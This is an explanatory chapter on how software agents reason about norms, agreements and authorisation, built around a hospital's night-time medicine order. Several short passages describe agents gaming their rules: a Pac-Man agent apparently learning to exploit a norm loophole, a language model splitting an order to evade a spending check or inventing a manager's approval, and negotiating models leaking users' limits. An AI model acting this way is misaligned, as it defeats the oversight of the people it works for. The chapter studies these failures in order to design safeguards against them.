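Olson and colleagues built these rules into SocialBot, a program that talks to people through Microsoft Teams. Users tell it what they like and who it may share this with, and it answers other users' questions under default prohibition. In each of the experiment's 1,536 synthetic dialogues, one user states two preferences and two norms, and then someone asks what that user likes.

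In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, SocialBot should answer "I can't say". The permission allows it to tell anyone about juice, while the prohibition stops it from telling Socrates about any drink. The prohibition prevails because the two rules only partly overlap.

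SocialBot answered correctly in all 1,536 dialogues, which is good evidence that it applies its rules as intended and understands the test sentences. The result is much weaker evidence that the rules capture what people mean, because Olson and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, and a real Plato might well have meant that Socrates could hear about the juice. They also calculate that random guessing would almost never get every answer right, but this adds little because nobody would expect a program that follows rules to guess.

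The test was also narrow, covering only one type of action, sharing preferences, and using a restricted set of sentence forms in its dialogues. SocialBot considers only one person's norms at a time. If Socrates had asked about a dinner that Plato and Karli attended together, the rules would not have determined whose wishes count. The hospital's agents face this situation constantly, because buyers, sellers and carriers all have their own norms. Like the conflict checkers, the program also depends on background facts, such as that juice is a drink.

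### When the principles disagree or give no verdict

The priority principles can conflict. Suppose the hospital's board had issued N2 and the head of the pharmacy had later issued N3. Authority would favour N2, but date would favour N3. Authority should normally come first, since otherwise a department could escape the board's spending limit by writing a newer or narrower rule.

Specificity and date are harder to rank. Suppose the issuer republishes all its norms every January, and N4 gets a new date while N5, through an oversight, keeps its old one. A system that puts date first would forbid the seller to give the carrier an address, and deliveries would stop. Ranking specificity above date avoids this. The opposite ranking makes more sense for an individual's changing wishes, provided that the system confirms any sweeping new instruction, for example by asking Karli whether "do not share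 my medical records" now includes her children. Under either ranking, the system should record when a norm last changed in substance, not when it was last published.

If the principles give no verdict, or only a weak one, the system can refer the case to a person. Vasconcelos and colleagues use their method to support such decisions. In their rescue example, the commander can either fly helicopters in bad weather or share intelligence with a partner whose helicopters are unaffected by it. The program identifies which ban each option would require narrowing, and the commander chooses. Somebody has to consider why the ban on flying exists, because narrowing it doesn't change the weather.

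For N2 and N3, a referral rule that only requires the agent to ask a manager would be useless, because the conflict arises when no manager answers. The rule has to name a deputy who is on duty at night and specify what the agent does if the deputy doesn't answer either. The agent could order as much as the limit allows, which is 357 doses for €9,996, and request approval for the rest in the morning. This order complies with N2 but falls 143 doses short of what N3 requires. N3 applies as soon as stock falls below two days' supply, so at three in the morning the hospital still has nearly two days' worth of the medicine. Waiting a few hours would violate N3 but probably harm nobody unless deliveries are slow.

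A person who decides such a case should also tell the issuer, who can write the decision into the norm. If N3 said "without approval up to €15,000", the two norms would no longer conflict over this order, and the agent could place it without using a priority principle.

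## Building norms into an agent's decisions

Until somebody rewrites N2 or N3, the buyer agent still has to act at three in the morning. A priority between the two norms settles which one prevails, but the agent also has goals, earlier decisions and a choice of plans. Three plans are worth comparing:

- **Full order:** The agent orders 500 doses now for €14,000. This violates N2.
- **Reduced order:** It orders 350 doses now for €9,800 and asks for approval of the other 150 in the morning. This violates N3.
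- **Waiting:** It orders nothing until a manager arrives. This also violates N3.

Each plan violates exactly one norm, so the rule "violate as few norms as possible" doesn't determine which to choose. Researchers have designed several kinds of agent that can make such a choice, but these agents don't all choose the same plan.

### Beliefs, desires and intentions

Most of these designs extend the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which describes an agent by what it takes to be true (beliefs), what it would like to bring about (desires) and what it has decided to do (intentions). The buyer agent might believe that stock is low, desire a better price and intend to buy from a particular seller on Thursday. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, considers its options, commits to one and acts.

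The model includes intentions because the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that they can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. An agent that has settled on Thursday's seller can stop comparing prices, which saves computation and makes its behaviour more stable.

The model has no separate place for norms. A programmer can build compliance into the agent's plans, but then the agent can't drop one obligation to keep another. Storing obligations as desires doesn't work well either, because the agent can't distinguish what the hospital requires from what would merely be nice.

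### BOID: four sets of rules and an order

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, gave obligations a component of their own, next to beliefs, intentions and desires. Each component contains rules of the form "if a, then b". The agent starts with its observations, which no rule can override, and adds conclusions step by step:

1. It fires belief rules until they yield nothing new.
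2. It moves to the next component in its order and fires one rule. A rule can fire only if its condition is among the conclusions so far and its own conclusion doesn't contradict them.
3. It returns to the belief rules to work out what follows from the new conclusion.
4. If no rule in a component can fire, it tries the next component. It stops when no rule in any component can fire.

A planner then turns the resulting set of conclusions, called an extension, into actions.

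The order of the components determines the agent's type, because earlier conclusions block later ones that contradict them. Four components allow 24 orders, but Broersen and colleagues consider only the six that start with beliefs, because an agent whose desires override its beliefs engages in wishful thinking. The agent is social in the three orders that put obligations before desires and selfish in the other three.

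An agent's decisions also depend on where it ranks its intentions. A stable agent ranks them above both obligations and desires. If it intends to go to the cinema and then learns that it is obliged to visit its mother, it goes to the cinema unless something makes it reconsider. A social agent that is also stable can therefore violate an obligation. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) write in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* that socially responsible BOID agents always fulfil their obligations, but this can be true only of those that rank obligations above earlier intentions.

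For the hospital, suppose the agent would like to wait because prices may fall. A simple set of rules would be:

```
Observations:  low_stock,  no_answer
               order_500 → over_limit
               at most one of order_500, order_350, wait
Beliefs:       b1: no_answer ⇒ no_approval
Obligations:   n2: no_approval ⇒ ¬over_limit
               n3: low_stock ⇒ order_500
Desires:       d1: low_stock ⇒ wait
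```

A selfish agent fires b1 and then d1. Once it has concluded that it will wait, n3 can't fire, so it orders nothing.

A social agent applies b1 and then the obligations, but the obligations conflict with each other. Ordering the four components doesn't resolve this conflict, so BOID also ranks the rules within each component. If n3 comes first, the agent concludes order_500, which implies over_limit and blocks n2, so it places the full order. If n2 comes first, the agent concludes that over_limit is false, and therefore that order_500 is false too. This blocks n3, so d1 fires and the social agent waits, as the selfish one does.

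No ranking produces the reduced order, because no rule mentions it. The designer has to add an obligation for the case where the full order is ruled out:

```
n3b: low_stock ∧ ¬order_500 ⇒ order_350
```

With this rule and n2 ranked first, the social agent places the reduced order.

The line "order_500 → over_limit" also has to be an observation. If it were a belief rule, n2 would block it instead of blocking n3. The agent would then conclude that it should order 500 doses and that this would keep it within the limit.

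Resolving conflicts one at a time also fails to account for duties that arise only once a decision is made. Broersen and colleagues illustrate this with an example from earlier work by Dignum and others. Al has promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and if he decides to let Bob down, he must tell him. This duty doesn't exist until Al has decided, but it ought to affect his decision, because failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable even if the task is trivial. The full version of BOID therefore builds several complete extensions before selecting one. The buyer agent would need this version if, for example, every violation of N2 triggered a duty to report to the finance department.

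### NoA: marking plans that violate norms

Kollingbaum and Norman's NoA architecture starts from the agent's plans. As Yan and colleagues describe it, the original version filters out every action that violates a norm the agent has adopted. Only the full order fulfils N3, but it violates N2, so the filter removes it and the agent has no plan left for N3. The agent then waits, unless it has some other reason to place the reduced order, such as a separate goal of keeping the ward supplied.

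A later version of NoA keeps these actions but marks them as violations, so the agent can decide whether to take them anyway. It would mark the full order as inconsistent with N2. The mark helps the agent, and also an auditor who later wants to know whether the agent broke the limit knowingly, but it doesn't show whether violating N2 is worse than violating N3.

Nu-BDI, a related architecture, attaches the relevant norms to each step of a plan, ranks the plans with a utility function and picks the one that violates the norms least. The designer has to supply the weights for the norms, and if N2 and N3 count equally, the three plans tie.

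### Planning with penalties

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, use such weights to choose between plans. Every goal has a value and every norm has a penalty for violating it. The agent considers all plans that achieve at least one goal, including those that violate norms, and chooses one with the highest total value after subtracting penalties. They argue that an agent is sometimes better off violating a norm, if complying would rule out an important goal or force it to violate a more important norm.

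In one example, an agent plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors is worth 18. The agent loses 5 if it builds a shelter within three time units of a shock, and 10 if it fails to stop water distribution within two time units of finding poison in the water.

The hospital's numbers could be on the same scale. Suppose that having at least 300 doses on order before the morning shift is worth 25, violating N2 costs 10 and violating N3 costs 5:

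| Plan | Goal | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full order | 25 | 10 (N2) | 15 |
| Reduced order | 25 | 5 (N3) | 20 |
| Waiting | 0 | 5 (N3) | −5 |

The agent places the reduced order. It wouldn't consider waiting at all, because that plan achieves no goal.

This result depends on details that a designer might settle without much thought. The full order would score highest if the penalty for violating N3 were 15 instead of 5, or if the goal required 500 doses. If the goal didn't mention the morning shift, waiting for a manager and then ordering all 500 doses would also score 20. The reduced order and waiting incur the same penalty because it doesn't depend on the size of the violation, so ordering 350 of the 500 doses counts as no better than ordering none.

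In the earthquake example, suppose the pause in water distribution made it impossible to get the hospital running. Ignoring the norm would then score 25 − 10 = 15, while obeying it would score nothing for the hospital, so the agent would recommend handing out water in which it had found poison. Nobody would want this, but the penalty of 10 may look reasonable until it is weighed against the 25 for the hospital. A norm that must hold whatever the agent stands to gain shouldn't be expressed as a penalty that other scores can outweigh.

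Yan and colleagues describe a framework by Fagundes and others in which an agent considers both the cost of a violation and the chance of getting caught. If only half of all violations of N2 were detected, the expected penalty would fall from 10 to 5, and the full order would score as well as the reduced one. Whoever enforces the norms must decide how large sanctions should be, but the hospital probably doesn't want its own agent to weigh its chances of getting caught.

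### Arguing from the interests at stake

A fixed ranking of desires and obligations ignores how much is at stake. Suppose an agent has an obligation to file a stock report by 04:00 and a desire to keep the ward supplied. If there is time for only one, a social BOID agent files the report.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Co-ordination and Co-operation in Agent Systems*, reject this kind of policy. Their agents instead consider how an action affects the interests of everyone concerned. An agent justifies an action with an argument of a standard form: in the present circumstances, this action will bring about a new situation, which achieves a goal and so promotes some value. The agent can attack such an argument with seventeen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether there are alternatives.

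In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's example, two trains, one eastbound and one westbound, wait at opposite ends of a single-track tunnel. A selfish but prudent eastbound train ranks its own safety first, then its own progress, then the other train's safety and finally the other train's progress. A moral train puts both trains' safety above both trains' progress. It doesn't have to sacrifice itself, but it won't risk the other train's safety to save time.

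The selfish train first argues for entering the tunnel, since that would promote its progress. But the other train might move too, and they could crash. The selfish train values safety more than progress, so it waits. If the westbound train reasons the same way, neither moves. A social law under which the eastbound train always gives way would end the deadlock.

In the hospital, the argument for the full order is that stock is low and 500 doses would restore it, which protects patients. The question about alternatives raises a strong objection, because the reduced order also protects patients, at least for the moment, and keeps spending under control. The argument for the reduced order can also be challenged. The hospital still has nearly two days' supply, so if the seller delivers within a day, waiting until eight o'clock endangers nobody, and the choice depends only on minor matters such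 as a second delivery charge. But if deliveries take three days, waiting could leave patients without the medicine, so the agent should order at once.

The answer therefore depends on the delivery time, as it should. A BOID agent would consider delivery times only if somebody had written them into its rules. But arguing from interests also takes a lot of modelling. Somebody has to list the values, specify which actions promote or harm them and for whom, and rank them. It is easy to rank patients' safety above control of spending, but harder to decide how much overspending is justified to avoid a small risk to patients.

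### A supervisor for a learned policy

Many agents learn how to act through reinforcement learning instead of planning with explicit rules. The agent receives rewards and penalties for its actions and learns a policy, which selects an action in each state. A common method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s, and the policy picks the action with the highest estimate. A designer can add penalties for violating norms, but this doesn't guarantee compliance, and any change to the norms requires retraining the agent.

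Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, left the learned policy alone and put a separate program in front of it. At each step, this supervisor works as follows:

1. It receives the current state and the list of possible actions.
2. It translates the state into facts and combines them with the norms, which are rules in defeasible deontic logic.
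3. A theorem prover called SPINdle derives which actions are obligatory or forbidden, using the same kind of proof that settled N4 and N5.
4. The supervisor removes the forbidden actions, and the policy picks the best of the rest.
5. If no action complies, the supervisor scores each one by the number of norms it follows minus the number it violates. The policy chooses among those with the highest score, and the supervisor records the situation.

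Neufeld and colleagues tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player moves through a maze, collecting 97 food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. After eating a power pellet, it can eat the ghosts for 200 points each. The "vegan" version forbids this with the norm "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts." That norm is too abstract for an agent that can only move in four directions or stop, so constitutive norms define which actions count as eating a ghost. For example, moving north counts if a vulnerable ghost could reach the cell to the north.

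In Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, the same team ran longer tests with more sets of norms. The results below are for a policy that had learned to hunt ghosts:

| Norms | Games played | Won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% | 1,503.5 | 1.70 |
| Vegan | 100 | 92% | 1,211.7 | 0.00 |
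| Vegan | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.043 |
| Vegan, and keep away from power pellets | 1,000 | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 |
| Vegan, and keep away from the areas around them | 1,000 | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 |

In the short test, the vegan norm lowered the agent's score by about 292 points per game. The drop was smaller than the roughly 340 points the agent had been earning from ghosts, because it also won slightly more often under the norm. The filter otherwise did little damage to the policy, which had not been trained to obey the norm.

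Pac-Man complied perfectly in the short test and almost perfectly over 1,000 games, in which it ate about 43 ghosts. According to the supervisor's records, nearly all of these violations happened when it was trapped between two vulnerable ghosts and every available action counted as eating one. Neufeld and colleagues proved that only two kinds of position leave the agent with no legal action, this one and a dead end with a ghost at the entrance.

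The hospital's case is harder because its norms conflict. If N2 has priority, the supervisor removes the full order, and the policy chooses between the reduced order and waiting, whichever earned more reward in training. If N3 has priority, the agent must place the full order. Without a priority, the two norms block each other, so the supervisor removes nothing, and the policy chooses among all three plans as if neither norm existed. The score for non-compliant actions wouldn't help even if the supervisor used it, since each plan follows one norm and violates the other.

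*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) describes a similar filter that handles such ties better. The filter uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for the best solutions consistent with a set of rules. Each norm has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight of violations at the highest level, then at the next level, and so on. If N2 and N3 have the same weight and level, the solver finds two equally good kinds of solution, one in which the full order is obligatory and one in which it is forbidden, and the system can pass the case to a person. The weights also allow several minor obligations together to balance a major one. Hatschka and colleagues report that in Pac-Man the filter performed comparably to the earlier supervisor and produced results that they consider ethically preferable.

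### Joining a language model to a norm reasoner

A language model could replace the learned policy, but the reasoner would then have to check each action after the model proposes it. In Pac-Man, the reasoner can check every action in advance because there are never more than five, but a language model can write any order or message.

*Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (Dong, 2025) describes a norm-governed design for reinsurance, which is insurance for insurance companies. Several agents built on language models have separate roles, such as interpreting contracts, setting prices and assessing capital. They exchange messages of fixed types, including proposals, critiques and constraints. A layer of explicit rules on solvency, regulation and company policy determines which joint actions are allowed, and people make the final decisions.

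Dong reports that in a synthetic environment, this design produced less variable prices, used capital more efficiently and read contract clauses more accurately than either fixed automation or a single language model. Some of this gain may come from dividing the work among several agents rather than from the norms, although Dong credits the admissibility rules and fixed message types with making the outcomes more stable and compliant. An independent test on real contracts would be stronger evidence, since the environment was artificial and Dong works for a company in the reinsurance business.

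Two designs from 2026 described earlier, *Springdrift* and the solver in *Confidently Wrong*, also decide the verdict by explicit rules. The solver was clearly more consistent than models that applied legislation directly, but that gain concerns reading rules rather than choosing among plans.

The gains are better documented than the drawbacks. Computing time is unlikely to be a problem. In the longer Pac-Man tests, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average to draw its conclusions from a set of rarely more than 50 rules, and about 46 milliseconds in the rare cases where it had to score non-compliant actions. A call to a language model usually takes far longer. The bigger problems are probably that translating the norms takes work and that a badly written norm blocks legitimate actions.

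A language model may also get around a check on single orders by splitting the emergency order in two, so the reasoner needs a record of past orders. Dong proves that a fixed workflow with no memory can't enforce norms that depend on what happened earlier. A designer can avoid this limit by storing the relevant history in the current state. The Pac-Man supervisor did this with facts that persisted through a game, such as "has already eaten the blue ghost". The hospital could keep a running total of unapproved spending.

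The reasoner should also take its facts from reliable sources. If the model's own message includes a claim that a manager approved the order, the reasoner should look for the approval in the ordering system when it checks N2.

### Agents that reason and agents that are filtered

A filtered agent's policy doesn't take the norms into account, so the agent can perform badly even when it complies, as the last two rows of the Pac-Man table show. In both, the agent had to keep away from the power pellets. It doesn't need them to win, but its policy kept recommending moves that the supervisor had removed, and the next best action was sometimes to stop. Pac-Man then stood still until a ghost caught it. In the last row, the norm also put some of the food off limits, which made winning impossible, and the agent lost every game.

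Filters also act late. The vegan Pac-Man ate ghosts because the supervisor looked only one step ahead and let it walk into a trap. The buyer agent is similarly trapped at three in the morning, when every plan violates some norm. An agent that reasoned about N2 and N3 in advance could have noticed at four in the afternoon that stock would probably run low overnight, and asked a manager to approve an emergency order while one was still in the building. This plan violates no norm, but no filter would have suggested it. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) revises the older architecture to make explicit how an agent adopts and ranks future goals, which is the sort of reasoning the buyer agent would need.

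Designers can also introduce norms earlier, while the agent is learning its policy. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) used the supervisor during training as well as during play, in a smaller version of Pac-Man. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) trained agents to minimise penalties for violations, and report that this worked for exceptions, deadlines and contrary-to-duty obligations in their case studies. But the norms then become part of the policy, so changing them will probably require more training, whereas a supervisor only needs a new set of rules.

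Training can also teach an agent to exploit the norms. In one of the Pac-Man tests, after a first violation, the agent was permitted to eat any further ghosts in that game. Over 1,000 games, it committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that the extra rewards had taught it to enter positions where eating a ghost became unavoidable. The evidence is weak, because there were about 43 violations under the ordinary vegan norm, and the difference could be chance. Still, their proposal to withhold rewards that result from a violation seems sensible.

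A different risk with agents that reason about norms is that they may decide not to comply. *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, treats this as part of being autonomous. Its agents first adopt a norm as members of a society, then decide whether to comply with it or reject it based on their own goals. To support this decision, each norm specifies who must do what and when, who benefits, which exceptions excuse an agent, and what rewards or punishments follow.

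The hospital can combine both approaches for its own buyer agent. The ordering system can block unapproved orders above €10,000 whatever the agent concludes, and the agent can take this limit into account when planning. The hospital can't filter the actions of the seller's agent, which runs on another company's computers. If that agent weighs N4 against the profit from selling customers' names, the hospital can only try to make complying the better choice for the seller.

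## Making agreements and keeping track of them

The hospital can't control the seller's agent, but it can offer money in exchange for a promise. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues point out in *Regulated MAS* that ordinary commerce has the same problem. Nobody can prevent a seller from failing to ship goods or a buyer from refusing to pay, so the two enter into a contract. The contract creates norms that bind only the two of them, and neither needs authority over the other.

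### The four parts of a commitment

The standard way of representing these norms comes from Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, who published a theory of commitments between agents in 1999. In its usual form, a commitment has four parts:

C(debtor, creditor, condition, result)

In a commitment, one party (the debtor) owes it to another (the creditor) to ensure a result if a condition holds. Dam, Mahala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams*, propose using commitments of this form in teams of people and language-model agents. In one example, a team leader tells a coding agent that she will review its code within 24 hours. A language model turns this into a commitment with the leader as debtor, the agent as creditor, submission of the code as the condition and a review within 24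 hours as the result.

Promise theory, a related approach, starts from promises, which are weaker than commitments. In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), a promise is a one-sided statement of intent that obliges nobody, and a contract consists of many promises approved jointly by the parties. A commitment creates an obligation from the start and gives its creditor a claim.

A commitment can go through the following events:

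| Event | What happens | Who brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The debtor takes on the commitment | Debtor |
| Triggered | The condition becomes true, so the debtor now owes the result | Depends on the condition |
| Discharged | The result becomes true | Usually the debtor |
| Violated | The deadline passes without the result | Debtor, by failing to act |
| Cancelled | The debtor withdraws | Debtor |
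| Released | The creditor waives its claim | Creditor |
| Delegated | Another agent takes over as debtor | Debtor |
| Assigned | Another agent takes over as creditor | Creditor |

If a debtor could cancel a commitment at any time, it would never violate one, so designers usually treat a cancellation as a violation if the condition has already come true. The contract should also specify whether the hospital still owes the money if it delegates payment to an outside accounts office that doesn't pay.

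Only the creditor can release the debtor from a promise. A language model might easily get this wrong in a group chat, the setting of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026). If the seller's agent has promised the hospital a delivery by noon and the carrier writes that tomorrow would be fine, the promise still stands.

### One order with two possible endings

The hospital's order consists of two linked commitments, and a third covers late payment:

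```
C1 = C(seller, buyer, order placed,         500 doses delivered within 24 hours of the order)
C2 = C(buyer, seller, 500 doses delivered,  €14,000 paid within 3 days of delivery)
C3 = C(buyer, seller, C2 violated,          €14,280 paid within 7 more days)
```

The result of C1 is the condition of C2, so the buyer owes nothing until the medicine arrives. C3 adds the €280 surcharge to the price and sets a deadline, which N6 lacks.

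Suppose a manager has approved the order and the buyer agent places it at 14:25 on Monday. A pharmacist signs for 500 doses at 10:00 on Tuesday, so the buyer has until 10:00 on Friday to pay. The table shows the state of each commitment after each event, first if the buyer pays on time and then if it doesn't:

| Event | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:25: order | Triggered | Created | Created |
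| Tuesday 10:00: delivery | Discharged | Triggered | Created |
| **On time:** buyer pays €14,000 on Thursday | Discharged | Discharged | Lapsed |
| **Late:** no payment by Friday 10:00 | Discharged | Violated | Triggered |
| **Late:** buyer pays €14,280 the next Monday | Discharged | Violated | Discharged |

In the late run, C2 stays violated after the buyer has paid everything it owes. The seller may want this record when deciding whether to give the hospital credit again. C3 serves the same purpose as a reparation chain in defeasible deontic logic, but it also names a creditor, so the seller can waive the surcharge if a bank caused the delay.

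Commitments leave the order of events more open than a protocol does, an advantage that Pınar Yolum and Singh stressed in 2002. If the buyer pays on Monday evening, before the delivery, it has discharged C2 early. A strict protocol might reject the payment because it came out of sequence.

Writing the order this way also exposes a gap. If only 300 doses arrive, the seller hasn't fulfilled C1, but the condition of C2 is also false, so the buyer has medicine worth €8,400 and no commitment to pay for it.

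Each side has to keep its own record. In *The Uses of Norms*, Singh, Arrott and colleagues describe agents that update the state of every norm whenever they observe an action, such as sending or receiving a message. Two such agents can disagree if one misses a message. If the pharmacist's signature never reaches the seller, the seller's agent will record the delivery as late. The hospital should therefore send a signed receipt and ask the seller to acknowledge it.

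### Negotiating the terms

Before they can commit themselves, the agents have to agree on terms. One classic method is for each agent to start with an ambitious target and lower it as a deadline approaches. The agent accepts the other side's latest offer if it meets the current target, and otherwise makes an offer that does. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, use a version of this as a baseline for language models. Applied to a price, their formula is:

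target(t) = limit + (opening − limit) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

Here T is the deadline and β determines how soon the agent concedes. Suppose the seller opens at €32 a dose and won't go below €26, while the buyer opens at €24 and won't go above €30. With an hour to negotiate and β = 1 for both, they agree on €28 after 40 minutes. If the seller concedes later, with β = 0.5, they agree on about €28.55, which earns the seller about €275 more on 500 doses. If the buyer also uses β = 0.5, the price returns to €28 and the negotiation takes 49 minutes.

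Language models can negotiate over more than price. In Sajja and Zimmermann's simulation, ContractSim, a customer and a supplier had up to 50 rounds to agree on several weeks of catering. Ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses could vary. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol played both roles in every combination, and 159 of 162 negotiations ended in a contract.

About 85% of the contracts could be expected to benefit both sides. But in one of the most uncertain environments, only three of the nine pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. Results from the simple concession method showed that such contracts were possible there.

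The models also left out clauses for when things go wrong unless they were prompted to include them. ContractSim recognises several that would help the hospital if only 300 doses arrived, such as reducing the next payment, adding the missing goods to the next delivery or substituting goods of equal value. Adding such clauses when prompted did little to make the contracts easier to keep.

An agent that bargains on a user's behalf also has to stay within the user's instructions. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests this. The models represented their users faithfully in 6% to 75% of scenarios, compared with 92% for a careful rule-based agent. When the user tightened a limit during the negotiation, 13% of the later agreements met the old limit but not the new one. The hospital's ordering system could catch that mistake by checking the final terms against the current limit.

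Other mistakes, such as revealing the user's limit, are harder to undo. A seller that knows the hospital will pay €30 has little reason to accept €28. When the other side used a pretext to ask for confidential information like this, the models revealed it in 2% to 56% of cases.

### Contracts whose clauses start and stop

A commitment such as C1 requires something to happen once. Other clauses require something to remain true for hours or years. The European research project CONTRACT developed electronic contracts for such relationships in the late 2000s. Besides stating who must do what, each clause has three conditions:

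- The start condition brings the clause into force.
- The maintenance condition has to stay true while the clause is in force. If it becomes false, somebody has violated the clause.
- The end condition takes the clause out of force.

For example, the hospital's medicine might have to stay between 2 and 8 °C. The clause starts when the carrier collects the medicine and ends when the pharmacist signs for it, and the temperature range is the maintenance condition. If the medicine warms to 12 °C on the road and cools again before it arrives, a thermometer at the hospital won't show the violation, but a program that checks the carrier's temperature log will find it.

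The project's aerospace case concerned aircraft engine maintenance under long-term contracts, in which an airline pays the manufacturer to keep its engines available instead of paying for each repair. A clause might take effect when an aircraft needs a replacement engine, limit the waiting time, and end when the aircraft has a working engine.

A contract may need rules about how a party can leave it. Singh and colleagues describe two research institutions that share instruments in a network of ocean observatories. Either institution can end the arrangement, but a norm might forbid the one leaving to abort experiments already running.

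### Promising the same stock twice

An engine manufacturer may have contracts with several airlines and too few spare engines for all of them. The medicine seller would face a simpler version of this problem if it had 700 doses in stock and promised 300 to each of three hospitals by the next morning. It could keep any two of these commitments but not all three, so checking them in pairs would miss the conflict.

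An exact check is easy for a single product that keeps well. The seller's agent sorts its commitments by deadline and, for each deadline, checks that the total doses due by then do not exceed the number it will have received. Suppose the agent has 700 doses, expects 300 more at noon tomorrow, and has promised 500 by 09:00. It can safely promise another buyer 400 by 17:00, because 900 doses will be due and it will have received 1,000. If the second buyer wants its doses by 10:00, the agent should refuse, because 900 would be due and it will have only 700.

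Conditional commitments complicate the check. A seller may offer the same 500 doses to three hospitals and expect only one to order. Reserving stock for every offer would be safe but would lose sales, so the seller may prefer to risk getting more orders than it can fill, as airlines do when they overbook. The seller could also make each offer conditional on the stock still being available, which would warn buyers that it might run out.

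The buyer can't run this check itself, because it doesn't know what the seller has promised to others. The hospital's own agents need a similar check on their budget, since two of them could commit the same money.

### Smart contracts and excuses

A smart contract is a program that automatically carries out the terms of an agreement, usually on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. On Monday, the buyer could deposit €14,000 with such a program, which would pay the seller once the carrier's system reported the delivery, or refund the buyer if no delivery was reported within 24 hours. Late payment would become impossible, so the parties wouldn't need C3. But the hospital would lose three days of credit and have to commit its money before receiving any medicine.

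The program regiments the agreement, so it has the usual weakness of regimentation. If the van arrives after 25 hours because the police closed a road or the hospital locked its own loading dock, the program still refunds the buyer. A purchasing manager might excuse a delay caused by the road closure, and few people would blame the seller for one caused by the locked dock.

A programmer can write some excuses into the code, such as a longer deadline if an official traffic feed shows a closed road. But someone has to foresee each excuse and find reliable data for it, and no data feed can show whether a carrier made a reasonable effort. The parties can instead name a human arbitrator to decide before the money moves, and the program then carries out that decision.

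A record of commitments can't show whether an excuse is valid either, but it doesn't move any money. It shows that the seller violated C1, and the hospital can then release the seller, insist on its rights or go to an arbitrator. Smart contracts seem best suited to terms that require little judgment.

### Recording what a person authorised

Before accepting an order for €14,000, the seller may want proof that somebody at the hospital authorised it. Companies are developing standards for this kind of proof, mostly with consumers in mind. One is AP2, which Google developed for purchases by software agents.

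The specification *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* uses signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these particular items. A payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If a person is present, they approve the final purchase directly. Otherwise the process works as follows:

1. The person approves an open version of each mandate, which sets limits on the purchase. They do this on a trusted screen, which ordinary code has to control, not a language model. The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so that other agents can't use them, and should expire as soon as the task allows.
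2. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs a description of the exact purchase.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase. They include a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's description, which would no longer match if anybody changed the description.
4. The merchant and the payment companies use ordinary code to check the closed mandates against the limits in the open ones, and return signed receipts.

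The agent may use an open mandate for another purchase only after it has received a rejection for the first. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the person and each company saw.

If N2 accepts approval in advance, a manager could give it before going home by signing an open mandate for 500 doses at no more than €14,000, valid until the next morning.

AP2 covers much less than the full life cycle of a commitment. The mandates prove that the hospital agreed to pay, but they don't track whether the medicine arrived on time. The specification also leaves it to others to define how one shopping agent delegates to another and how disputes are resolved.

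The standards are still changing. According to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue on online payments* (2026), Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards, and Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a shared record of the actions a user has approved. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) describes a draft framework from EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for payment cards. The framework would let the companies handling a card payment see what the consumer authorised.

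We have little experience with any of this at scale. Mastercard's chief executive says in The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* that the agentic commerce market is in its early days, and that volumes are growing but not yet significant.

### When an agent's agreement is legally binding

A signed mandate is evidence, but the law determines whether the hospital has to pay. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) is a template that countries can enact, so it binds nobody until a country does. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, drafted it. Four of its rules matter most for the hospital:

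- **Validity:** A court may not reject a contract solely because no human reviewed it.
- **Code and changing data:** Nor may a court reject a contract solely because its terms are in computer code or depend on changing data, such as a market price.
- **Attribution:** The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated system's action is. If they haven't, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected.
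- **Unexpected actions (optional):** The other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

If the buyer agent orders 500 doses at night without the approval that N2 requires, the order still counts as the hospital's under these rules. The optional rule probably wouldn't help the hospital, since a seller has no reason to be surprised by a hospital's order for €14,000 of medicine. If a software fault turned 500 doses into 500,000, the hospital would have a much better case, because any seller should notice an order for €14 million.

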